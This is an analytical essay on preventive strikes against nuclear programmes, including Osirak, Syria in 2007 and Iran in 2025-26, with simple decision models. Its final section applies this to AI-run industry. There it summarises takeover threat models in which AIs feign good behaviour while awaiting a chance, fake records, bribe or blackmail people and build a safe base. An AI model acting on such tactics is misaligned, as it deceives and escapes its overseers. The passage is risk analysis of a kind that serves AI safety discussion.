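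In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro applied this comparison to military programmes that a state chooses to start. A threat of preventive war is believable only if the shift in power outweighs the losses from the war. If everyone can see the decision to build, a state facing a believable threat expects an attack and does not start, so peace holds. If the programme might escape notice, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret. Its adversaries know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

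If Debs and Monteiro are right, the programmes that governments watched for years are a biased sample. A state that expects foreigners to notice its programme and attack will often not begin, so those that build in plain view tend to be the ones that doubt they will be attacked. North Korea had reason to doubt it because its artillery could hit Seoul, and Pakistan because the American government needed its help. Nicholas Miller argued that the same kind of selection makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

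### Watching an uncertain programme

A government willing to fight to prevent another state from getting a bomb still has to decide when to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a government watching another state's programme, which must pass through two stages to produce a weapon. The government knows the other state is trying to build one, but only occasionally gets reliable evidence of its progress. In each period, the government can either attack or offer a settlement and keep watching.

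Waiting postpones the harm a war would do, and new intelligence may show that the programme is still at the first stage and need not be attacked yet. A government that would attack an advanced programme therefore usually tolerates an early one. But every period of waiting also gives the programme another chance to succeed, so the government attacks if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, or if too long passes without news.

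For a programme known to be at the second stage, the condition for attacking in Bas and Coe's appendix can be rearranged as

δλ / (1 − δ) × (p − pₙ − c) > 1 − p + a

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and δ is the value the government puts on the next period compared with this one. The government's chance of winning a war is p before its opponent has the bomb and pₙ afterwards. Their combined losses from fighting are c, and the government's part of those losses is a. The left side is the expected future gain from preventing the bomb. The right side is what the government gives up now by fighting instead of pressing a weaker opponent for everything in dispute.

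The earlier example used p = 0.9, pₙ = 0.55, c = 0.06 and a = 0.05, from one of the appendix's simulations. If δ is 0.8, as in that simulation, attacking is better than waiting when the programme's chance of success is above about 13 per cent per period. If the government's own cost of war doubles, the threshold rises to about 21 per cent. A government facing a costly war can therefore know that a programme is in its last stage and still wait.

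A government usually does not know which stage a programme has reached. Suppose a programme has a 30 per cent chance each year of passing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of passing the second. After one year without news, the government should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 28 per cent. That rises to 60 per cent after three years and 77 per cent after five. At some point the suspicion alone may justify an attack, which may turn out to be a mistake because the programme never left the first stage.

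If the second stage is easier than the first, the government's estimate of the chance that a programme has reached the second stage levels off. With a 50 per cent yearly chance of passing the second stage, the estimate never rises above 43 per cent, because a programme that had got that far would probably have produced a bomb already. A government that needs to be surer than that before it attacks will wait for proof, which may come too late. Suppose the programme has reached the second stage, and that each year the state has a 30 per cent chance of finishing the bomb and the government has a 30 per cent chance of getting proof. The state then gets its bomb first about 59 per cent of the time, even though the government would attack as soon as it had proof.

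Bas and Coe also found that measures against a programme can backfire. A delay too small to change when the government would attack lowers the chance of a bomb, but a larger one can persuade the government to wait so much longer that the chance rises. Better monitoring can also raise the chance when a government is quick to attack, because the government may wait after learning that the programme is still at the first stage, which gives the state more time. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, who were writing about whether outsiders can see the decision to build, while the government in Bas and Coe's model already knows about that decision and is trying to find out how far the work has got.

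The historical record gives the model some support. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, governments attacked in about 6 per cent of the peacetime cases in which intelligence suggested a nuclear programme was less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent of those in which success seemed further off. They were more than 14 times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near, but even then they rarely attacked.

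The test's measure of what governments believed is imperfect. Bas and Coe relied mainly on American estimates, even when the likely attacker was another country, because they had no equivalent records from other governments. Governments may also study a programme more closely when they are already considering an attack.

Another problem with waiting until a programme is close to a bomb is that a government may get no warning before the bomb is built. By Bas and Coe's reading, American analysts never judged between 1995 and 2006 that North Korea was approaching its first bomb. By 2001 they had concluded that it had already built one in the mid-1990s.

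Uncertainty can also help prevent war. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by Bas and Robert Schub, finds that earlier models predict too many wars because they leave out the fact that states keep revising their uncertain estimates of each other's power. A government whose chance to attack seems to be closing may therefore feel less urgency to act.

### Attack now or next year?

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how small changes can reverse the decision. A government can attack a programme now at cost C or wait a year. During that year there is a chance h that the programme succeeds, which brings a loss L, and a chance w that it ends without force, perhaps through a deal or a change of government. If neither happens, the government attacks next year at cost D. It expects next year to be its last chance. Waiting is better if

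hL + (1 − h − w)D < C

Let L be 10, let the loss from an attack be 4 in either year, and let h be 5 per cent and w 10 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.85 × 4 = 3.9, slightly less than the 4 from attacking now, so the government waits. If the other state moves its centrifuges under a mountain and the loss from attacking next year rises to 5, the expected loss from waiting is 4.75 and the government should attack now. If D reaches 10, attacking next year would be as bad as the bomb itself and not worth doing. The government would then have to live with the bomb, and the expected loss from waiting would rise to 9.

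| What changes | Cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3.9 | Wait |
| Chance of success this year is 10 per cent | 4 | 4.2 | Attack |
| No chance that the programme ends without force | 4 | 4.3 | Attack |
| Next year's attack costs 5 | 4 | 4.75 | Attack |
| Next year's attack costs 10 or more | 4 | 9 | Attack |
| An attack costs 3 now but 4 next year | 3 | 3.9 | Attack |

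The last row resembles Israel's position in June 2025, when Iran's allies and air defences were unusually weak. The mountain resembles Fordow in 2012, where D was lower for the United States than for Israel because the United States had heavier bombs.

Suppose the government waits a year, and the programme neither succeeds nor ends. If the estimates are unchanged and there is still another year left in which to attack, the government will decide to wait again for the same reasons. After ten such years, there is a 27 per cent chance that the other state has the bomb and a 20 per cent chance that the programme is still running. In the remaining cases, just over half, it has ended without force. If the government keeps waiting until the programme either succeeds or ends, there is a one in three chance that the other state gets the bomb, even though waiting was the right choice each year on the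 evidence available.

That assumes the estimates are right. With the other starting numbers unchanged, attacking becomes the better choice once h passes 6.7 per cent. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a 5 per cent yearly risk from a 7 per cent one, and American analysts have misjudged programmes by years. A government that underestimates the programme will wait too long, and so will one that sets w too high because it is overconfident in diplomacy.

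An error about D can be much more serious. A government that expects an attack next year to bring losses of 4, and then finds that they would exceed 10, has missed its chance to attack while the losses were acceptable. The United States was close to this position once the fuel rods left Yongbyon in 2003.

In the first row, the loss from attacking too early is only 0.1 greater than the loss from waiting, but this assumes that the programme exists. If the other state has already given it up, as Iraq had by 2003, attacking brings a loss of 4, compared with none from waiting.

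### Early deals and late deals

A deal can spare both sides this choice if each has a reason to keep it. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe conclude that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. The two sides can then share the benefits of avoiding it. If the watching government would have tolerated the bomb anyway, it has much less reason to make the concessions needed to prevent it.

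Bas and Coe expect deals when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. Sanctions can enforce an early deal, and the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late one. In between, the programme may be too advanced for sanctions to hold back but not alarming enough to make a threat of attack believable. The late deal must also offer the state more, despite the harsher threat. A state that foresees this will refuse the early deal and keep building until the better offer comes. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

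The main deals with North Korea and Iran both came late, and neither side could be sure the other would keep them. North Korea cheated on its deal, and the United States withdrew from Iran's. A state that gives up its programme also loses the leverage that made others bargain with it. Eight years after Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme, rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew him.

Spaniel (2019) is more hopeful about such bargains. In that model, a state doesn't build if the threat of preventive war is credible or if a bomb would cost too much. Otherwise, its opponent offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts at once. The concessions have to continue, though, because the state can start building if they stop. Even if a government would gain from offering them, its legislature may be reluctant to fund them, as with North Korea's fuel oil.

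### Waiting for someone else

Bas and Coe's model has only one government watching a nuclear programme, but most real programmes worry several. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) classified states that had explored or pursued nuclear weapons and listed the countries that each saw as a direct threat and that might go to war with it independently. These countries were also the most likely to consider attacking its programme. The paper lists Libya and Morocco for Algeria, and Indonesia and China for Australia.

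A successful attack protects every government that feared the bomb, but the attacker bears most of the burden, so each may prefer that another does it. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the earlier example, a government loses 10 if the bomb is built and 4 if it attacks. A single threatened government that had to act now or never would attack. If there are two and they can't coordinate, each will take some risk that neither acts. In equilibrium, each holds back 40 per cent of the time, because a 40 per cent chance that the other fails to act makes the expected loss from waiting 4, the same as the loss from attacking. Both therefore hold back 16 per cent of the time. With five governments, the chance that nobody acts doubles to 32 per cent.

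Real governments can talk to one another, and they are rarely equally threatened. The one with the most to lose may attack alone, as Israel did against Syria's reactor after President George W. Bush declined to. Several possible attackers can therefore make an attack more likely, because only one of them has to be willing. But governments can also use talks to pass the task to someone else, as the British did when they told Carter's envoy that the solution to Pakistan's programme lay with India.

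Free riding does more damage to sanctions and export controls than to military strikes. One air force can bomb a plant, but controls on centrifuge parts work only if nearly every supplier takes part. Each supplier that does so gives up sales, and a single one that keeps selling can undo much of what the others achieve. China's trade with North Korea had this effect on the sanctions.

### Elections and beliefs

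The models also treat a government as one person who cares about every future cost, but leaders know that a successor may bear some of those costs. If a leader has an even chance of leaving office before next year's attack and ignores any attack that a successor would have to order, the starting numbers put that leader's cost of waiting at 0.5 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.2. An attack today costs 4, so waiting looks better to that leader, and it still would if next year's attack cost 5.

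Domestic politics can push a leader to attack rather than wait, since a threatened public may reward an attack. But a leader who wants to act may lack the votes in cabinet, as Netanyahu said he did before 2025.

Leaders also disagree about how bad a nuclear-armed opponent would be. In the example, a leader who puts the loss at 10 may attack, but one who puts it at 3 will never accept a loss of 4 to prevent it, however good the intelligence. Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that such personal beliefs drive a state's policy towards other countries' nuclear programmes. Her book compares five American presidents, from John F. Kennedy to George W. Bush, and several Israeli prime ministers.

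Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson are useful to compare because they faced the same Chinese nuclear programme within about a year of each other and had many of the same advisers. A review of Whitlark's article on nuclear beliefs, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), describes Kennedy as deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, which led him to consider a range of military options. Johnson was more optimistic about living with a nuclear China, and his administration seems to have dropped those options just before China's first test.

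In the version published by ISSF, an online forum for international security scholars, the reviewer found the account compelling but noted a few historical anomalies in the Johnson case. Johnson had not completely ruled out force, and with an election coming, his political interests aligned with his beliefs. Kennedy died eleven months before the Chinese test, and nobody can know whether his pessimism would have led him to order an attack.

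## What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

A government choosing between attacking and waiting has to guess how long an attack would delay the programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country built a bomb. But Iraq spent the decade after the raid on a much larger secret programme. In Iran, the 2025 bombing wrecked the known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that other governments had used to track how much uranium Iran had.

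### Sixteen attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps published a study in 2011 of what attacks on nuclear programmes achieved, following their earlier study of why states launch them. The 2011 study covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and separates peacetime raids from wartime ones. Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for direct damage and for indirect effects, such as foreign suppliers becoming less willing to help the target.

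"Seen but Not Stopped" reports that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least support.

Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and the peacetime result depends mainly on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Any estimate of delay also requires a guess about how fast the programme would have advanced without the attack. Scholars still disagree about whether the 1981 raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

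The wartime cases show how much effort it can take to disable even one plant. In the Second World War, the Allies regarded a heavy-water plant in Norway as the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. Allied aircraft bombed it in November 1943 and set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

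### Iraq, 1981

Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed instead to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium for bombs. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", as Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

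Israel tried other measures before it bombed the reactor. It asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project. In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike to his security cabinet. His deputy and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a strike would succeed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material.

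On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs destroyed the reactor vessel's containment and the control room, but that many underground components suffered little or no damage. The agency thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, but France never did.

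How much the raid delayed Iraq depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The last column of the table shows how long Iraq would have needed to collect 8 kilograms, the IAEA's rough measure for one bomb.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with uranium in the core's spare positions | About 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq | About 2 kg | 4 years |
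| France | About 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | Up to 10 kg | Under 1 year |

All these figures assume that nobody intervened. But French technicians worked at the site, and the CIA thought Iraq would find it very hard to build a uranium blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing. Reiter adds that making plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up far more fuel than research would have, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

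Iraq might instead have taken the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 per cent. France had delivered about 12 kilograms, less than half a bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a declassified American cable in which a French official told American diplomats in July 1980 that France, without Iraq's knowledge, was irradiating the fuel before delivery so that nobody could use it in a weapon.

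### A larger secret programme

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. It describes Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". It concludes that the attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route.

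In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar later ran the programme, which according to Reiter grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter relies partly on accounts by former Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another on some points. One account has Saddam ordering a bomb as early as December 1979, so the raid may have enlarged an existing effort instead of starting one.

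The new programme was also much harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. Two years after the raid, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, though it had noticed that Iraq was newly concerned with secrecy.

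When Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. In the war that followed the invasion, American forces bombed the nuclear plants they knew about. UN inspectors then found and dismantled the rest.

Defenders of the raid argue that it removed Iraq's nearest route to a bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's ablest defender, points out that Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where engineering and supply problems kept it from getting a bomb by 1991. The CIA judged in 1983 that the raid had eliminated Iraq's short-term options until the reactor was rebuilt. Ehud Barak has put the delay at up to 15 years.

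Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq also had not finished designing a weapon by 1991, so it probably would not have had a bomb by then, whichever material it used. Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to rebuild the reactor as a benefit of the raid. But François Mitterrand had become the French president a month before the raid and already wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, so France might have become stricter anyway.

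The raid on Osirak closed Iraq's nearest route to a bomb, but that route depended on a reactor full of French technicians. Iraq then took a longer route that nobody was watching. Saddam might have started secret enrichment even without the raid, once he realised how little he could get from Osirak, so the programme that followed cannot be blamed entirely on the raid. The raid also explains little of why Iraq never built a bomb, because the 1991 war and the inspectors stopped the programme that came closest to producing one.

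### Syria, 2007

In March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered a house in Vienna while the head of Syria's atomic energy commission was out, and copied secret files from his computer (Makovsky, *The Silent Strike*, 2012). The next month Mossad's chief, Meir Dagan, revealed at the White House that Syria had nearly finished a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*.

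Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian site. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but he worried about the political reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other plants such a programme would need. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, also expected an American strike to lead to all-out war, because his analysts thought President Bashar al-Assad would retaliate.

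Bush telephoned Olmert in July 2007 and said he preferred diplomacy. According to an American adviser's account in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, Olmert answered, "If you're not going to act against the reactor, then we are."

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, and the Israeli government said nothing about it. In *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, Amos Yadlin argues that this silence prevented a war. Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence at the time and had flown in the 1981 raid. Syria bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons, but Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened and so did not have to respond. Ynet reports that Hayden later told an interviewer that Dagan had been right about Assad and "my analysts were wrong".

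Syria was an easier target than Iran because its known route to plutonium ran through one isolated building. The building stood above ground, and because the reactor had not started, bombing it did not risk a radioactive cloud. Syria also depended on North Korean engineers and could not easily replace what it had lost. It bulldozed the ruins, and nobody has found evidence that it built another reactor.

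Yadlin credits the raid with keeping a reactor out of the hands of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that later captured the area. He also acknowledges that Syria's civil war did much to prolong the delay. The best evidence for the raid's own effect therefore comes from the roughly three and a half years before the war began in 2011, when Assad had time to start again but apparently did not.

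### Iran after the bombing

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. Officials immediately disagreed about how long the damage would hold Iran back.

| Who gave the estimate, in June or July 2025 | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, director of the IAEA | Some centrifuges could be enriching again within months |
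| Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Key plants would take years to rebuild |
| Israel's atomic energy commission | A delay of many years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they are about different things. Grossi estimated how soon Iran could run a few cascades, while Ratcliffe estimated how long it would take to replace whole plants. The officials also had different interests, since both governments wanted their operation to look successful.

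More than a year later, the shortest estimates look too low for the bombed plants. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran had repaired them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran may have been able to rebuild sooner and held off for fear that Israel or the United States would bomb the plants again. Satellite photographs from January 2026 show new structures over damaged parts of the Isfahan complex, which could be repairs or covers to hide work underneath.

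The war that began in February 2026 probably added less to the delay, because most of its targets were not nuclear.

Neither campaign is known to have destroyed Iran's most dangerous nuclear material, its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. In August 2026 experts still thought Iran might have that much, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). An analysis in The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of the uranium would take weeks, if not months, and require special machines and protective suits.

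Once Iran had the uranium, it would not need to rebuild Natanz to use it. Nearly all the enrichment work is already done, so a few hundred good centrifuges could finish enough for a bomb within weeks. That makes the enrichment plant Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the bombing especially important. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or status. If the plant survived and Iran can reach its uranium, the delay could be much shorter than the damage elsewhere suggests.

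### What the attackers can no longer see

Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium until June 2025. Since then they have inspected only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, although the IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. Murphy reported for Reuters that at the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile for a year and a half.

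The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump is threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Iran may be using these complaints as an excuse, but it also has a practical reason to keep inspectors out while it expects another attack, because a report on what survived would help anyone planning one.

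Acting on what they had seen therefore left the attackers able to see less. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this can cost. Let *a* be the chance that a state tries to build a bomb in a given year, and *d* the chance that others notice in time. The chance of an attempt that nobody notices is

a × (1 − d)

Suppose that before an attack the yearly chance of an attempt, *a*, is 5 per cent and the chance that others notice it, *d*, is 90 per cent. The chance of an unnoticed attempt is then 0.5 per cent a year. If the attack halves *a* to 2.5 per cent but the loss of inspectors cuts *d* to 60 per cent, the chance of an unnoticed attempt doubles to 1 per cent. The attack would have to cut *a* by three quarters to keep that chance from rising. Noticed attempts do become rarer, which strengthens the case for attacking if governments would have failed to stop them.

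After 1981, Iraq kept admitting inspectors while it hid its new programme. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that an attack can give the outside world "a false sense of security". Foreign governments do not have that sense of security about Iran, because they know they have lost track of its uranium. This makes them more likely to attack again on suspicion alone.

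### Were the strikes on Iran worth it?

Eisenstadt argues that the 2025 strikes ended a dangerous situation in which Iran was stockpiling highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons research and expanding its missile force. He accepts that they could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb. But Iranians who prefer to keep only the option of building one now have a better argument too, because Israeli spies have penetrated the programme and aircraft can reach it, so any attempt to build a weapon might only bring more strikes. Eisenstadt thinks much depends on what follows, whether that is a better deal or continued pressure to keep Iran from rebuilding.

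Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, is more sceptical, arguing in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* that an air war can wreck enrichment plants but cannot eliminate a programme as large as Iran's without ground troops. Iran could now copy North Korea by hiding its work until it is ready to test a bomb. Other countries with nuclear programmes may also conclude that openness makes them easier to bomb.

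In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer made a related prediction about Iran. She expected attacks to discourage states that had hardly started a nuclear programme, because rebuilding would seem too expensive, and to have mixed results against states that were further along. She considered it most dangerous to attack a country that could already make the material for a bomb but whose leaders had not agreed to build one. She thought Iran was such a country, and that an attack could speed up its programme.

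Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted in 2012 that bombing Iran would work. They pointed out that Iran had spread its plants over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the skilled people to rebuild without much foreign help. They were too pessimistic about the known plants, which Israel and the United States disabled. Their warning about secret sites looks more accurate, given the missing uranium and the uninspected plant. Iran has not yet rebuilt, so their point about its ability to do so remains untested.

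As of November 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran was racing for a bomb. This gives Eisenstadt's view some support, although the CIA could have written the same about Iraq in 1983. The 2025 strikes also had a substantial benefit. Iran had been about a week from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb, and after the strikes it went more than a year without any known enrichment. But the strikes also left enough material for ten bombs unaccounted for.

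The 2015 deal had kept Iran about a year from that point, with inspectors present and no war, until the United States withdrew. The case for the strikes is stronger if no similar deal was available in 2025, but that is uncertain because Israel interrupted the talks. The nuclear case for the 2026 war is weaker because Iran's known enrichment plants were already out of action and the second war cost far more than the first.

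### What made attacks effective

The raids on Iraq and Syria worked as well as they did partly because each programme had a single bottleneck. An attacker can stop plutonium production by destroying any one essential step, but to stop enrichment it has to find and destroy every centrifuge plant, because the plants can replace one another. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of five plants, it has only a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five.

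| Target | Single bottleneck | Stage of the programme | Dependence on foreign help | Further attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Reactor not yet running | High | None until 1991 | Reactor never rebuilt, but secret enrichment grew |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | A few years from a bomb | Moderate | 1993 and 1998 | Many plants escaped; inspectors dismantled them |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Reactor not yet running | High | None | No known attempt to rebuild |
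| Iran, 2025 | No | Days from one bomb's worth of material | Low | 2026 | Known plants out of action; uranium unaccounted for |

Attacking early also helps, especially against a reactor, because the target has less to rebuild with and the attacker does not risk spreading radioactive material. But the evidence is weak at that stage. Yadlin says that an attack is most feasible when it seems least legitimate, and that the reactor may be running by the time an attack seems justified. An early attack may also hit a site that was never going to produce a bomb, as Israel's attack on Osirak probably did.

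The damage from an attack lasts longer when a programme depends on foreign suppliers. Iraq could not replace Osirak without France, and Syria could not build another reactor without North Korea. Iran makes its own centrifuges and has trained thousands of people to run them, so bombing a centrifuge hall delays its programme and costs it money, but Iran can still build another.

Against a state like that, an attacker has to be willing to strike again. If each successful attack delays a programme by two years, an attacker that wants to delay it by ten needs five successes in a row. If each attack has an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work is about one in three. The odds may get worse, since the target learns from every raid which facilities to hide and where to build underground.

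Repeated attacks also require public support and enough of the right bombs, and Dumbacher thinks the United States could run short of both. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, concluded from Iraq that bombing alone will not stop a country determined to get nuclear weapons. He argues that if its leaders will not give up, someone has to go in on the ground and dismantle what is left.

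## How far the precedent applies to an industrial buildup run by AI

The governments that worried about Kahuta, Yongbyon and Natanz disliked those plants from the start, but an industry run by AI might begin with everyone's approval. The argument that people would see and stop a hostile AI's factories assumes that the AI would be building them against human wishes. Several writers reply that people will build the factories themselves for profit, and will let AI run them long before anyone has a reason to object.

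### Building with permission

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version of this reply in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that AI systems are about as capable as people and, for whatever reason, want to overthrow them. By his estimate, a company that had just trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. In his scenario, companies would run huge numbers of copies because it was profitable, and the AIs would spread into management, vehicles, robots and weapons. Most of them would behave well while they waited for a chance to win.

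Karnofsky accepted part of the visible-industry argument. If the AIs' intentions became obvious too early, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers, so the AIs would need at least one safe base. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people to acquire land and servers for them, and the base would then officially be human property. Or they could stay in a company's data centre and fake records to make it seem that they were working for the company. Once a base had enough weapons and human allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but he pointed out that people can start fighting very quickly in a revolution.

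In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe. It involves no secret base. AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong. They also write most of the world's software, would fight its wars, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano does not think this is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems eventually become able to take over if they all tried. Those futures go well because, before letting AI systems reach that point, people wait until they have good reason to think the systems won't try.

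People would know about an AI-run industrial buildup because they would have ordered it, but they would still have to notice if the factories began to serve someone else's purposes.

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has tried to estimate how fast such an industry could grow. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the group calls a rough note, begins with AI systems directing human workers through cameras and microphones. Better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the stock might double in about a year at first, and eventually in weeks or days.

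Faster growth would shorten the warning time. If people become alarmed when the industry is one eighth of the size at which they could no longer stop it, they have only as long as the industry takes to double three times.

| Time to double | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Six years (the most recent doubling) | 18 years |
| One year (Forethought's early estimate for AI-run industry) | 3 years |
| Six weeks (how fast rats multiply in good conditions, one of Forethought's guides to the upper limit) | About 4 months |

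Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra expected AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate as soon as AI could do the work. She doubted that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also predicted an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few human workers are. AIs might get some of what they need by manipulating or coercing people, and might even take control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

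In his debate with Cotra, Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, spread over mines, forests and telephone poles around the world, and he hopes they would refuse. If he is right, an AI would have to keep people's cooperation for many years after it started giving orders.

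A buildup without permission would look very different. Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer describes how an AI might make the Earth too hot for people. It would have to evade international monitoring and arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. An operation of that size would be hard to hide or explain, whereas a factory that makes robots for sale has an ordinary commercial purpose and would not have to be disguised.

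### The nuclear obstacles in the AI case

The United States put up with Kahuta for the sake of the war in Afghanistan, but it gained nothing from the centrifuges themselves. People want AI-run plants for what they would provide. Forethought expects them to offer cheap labour, relief from hunger and disease, and new weapons that rival states will compete to develop. A government that closed its factories would give up those benefits while its rivals might keep theirs. Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution because people care a great deal about its benefits. Competing aims are therefore a much stronger obstacle to stopping an AI buildup than they were to stopping the nuclear programmes.

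The danger of retaliation depends on whose plants they are. A government that closes a factory on its own territory risks lawsuits and lost output, but not artillery fire on its capital, so retaliation is at first a far weaker obstacle than it was in Korea. The danger would grow if AI came to operate much of the country's weaponry, just as a strike on North Korea became more dangerous as its arsenal grew. If the plants belong to a rival with nuclear weapons, retaliation is a stronger obstacle than it was in Iraq, Syria or Iran, none of which had a bomb when other countries attacked its programme.

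Lawful use gives even more cover to an AI-run buildup than it gave to Iran's enrichment. Iran's treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy came with inspections, and foreign governments could watch for enrichment beyond civilian needs. No treaty limits robots or chips, and nearly everything an AI-run industry makes would have a civilian use. The owners of an AI-run factory could also honestly believe that it was safe and be wrong, whereas Iran's leaders knew they were keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon.

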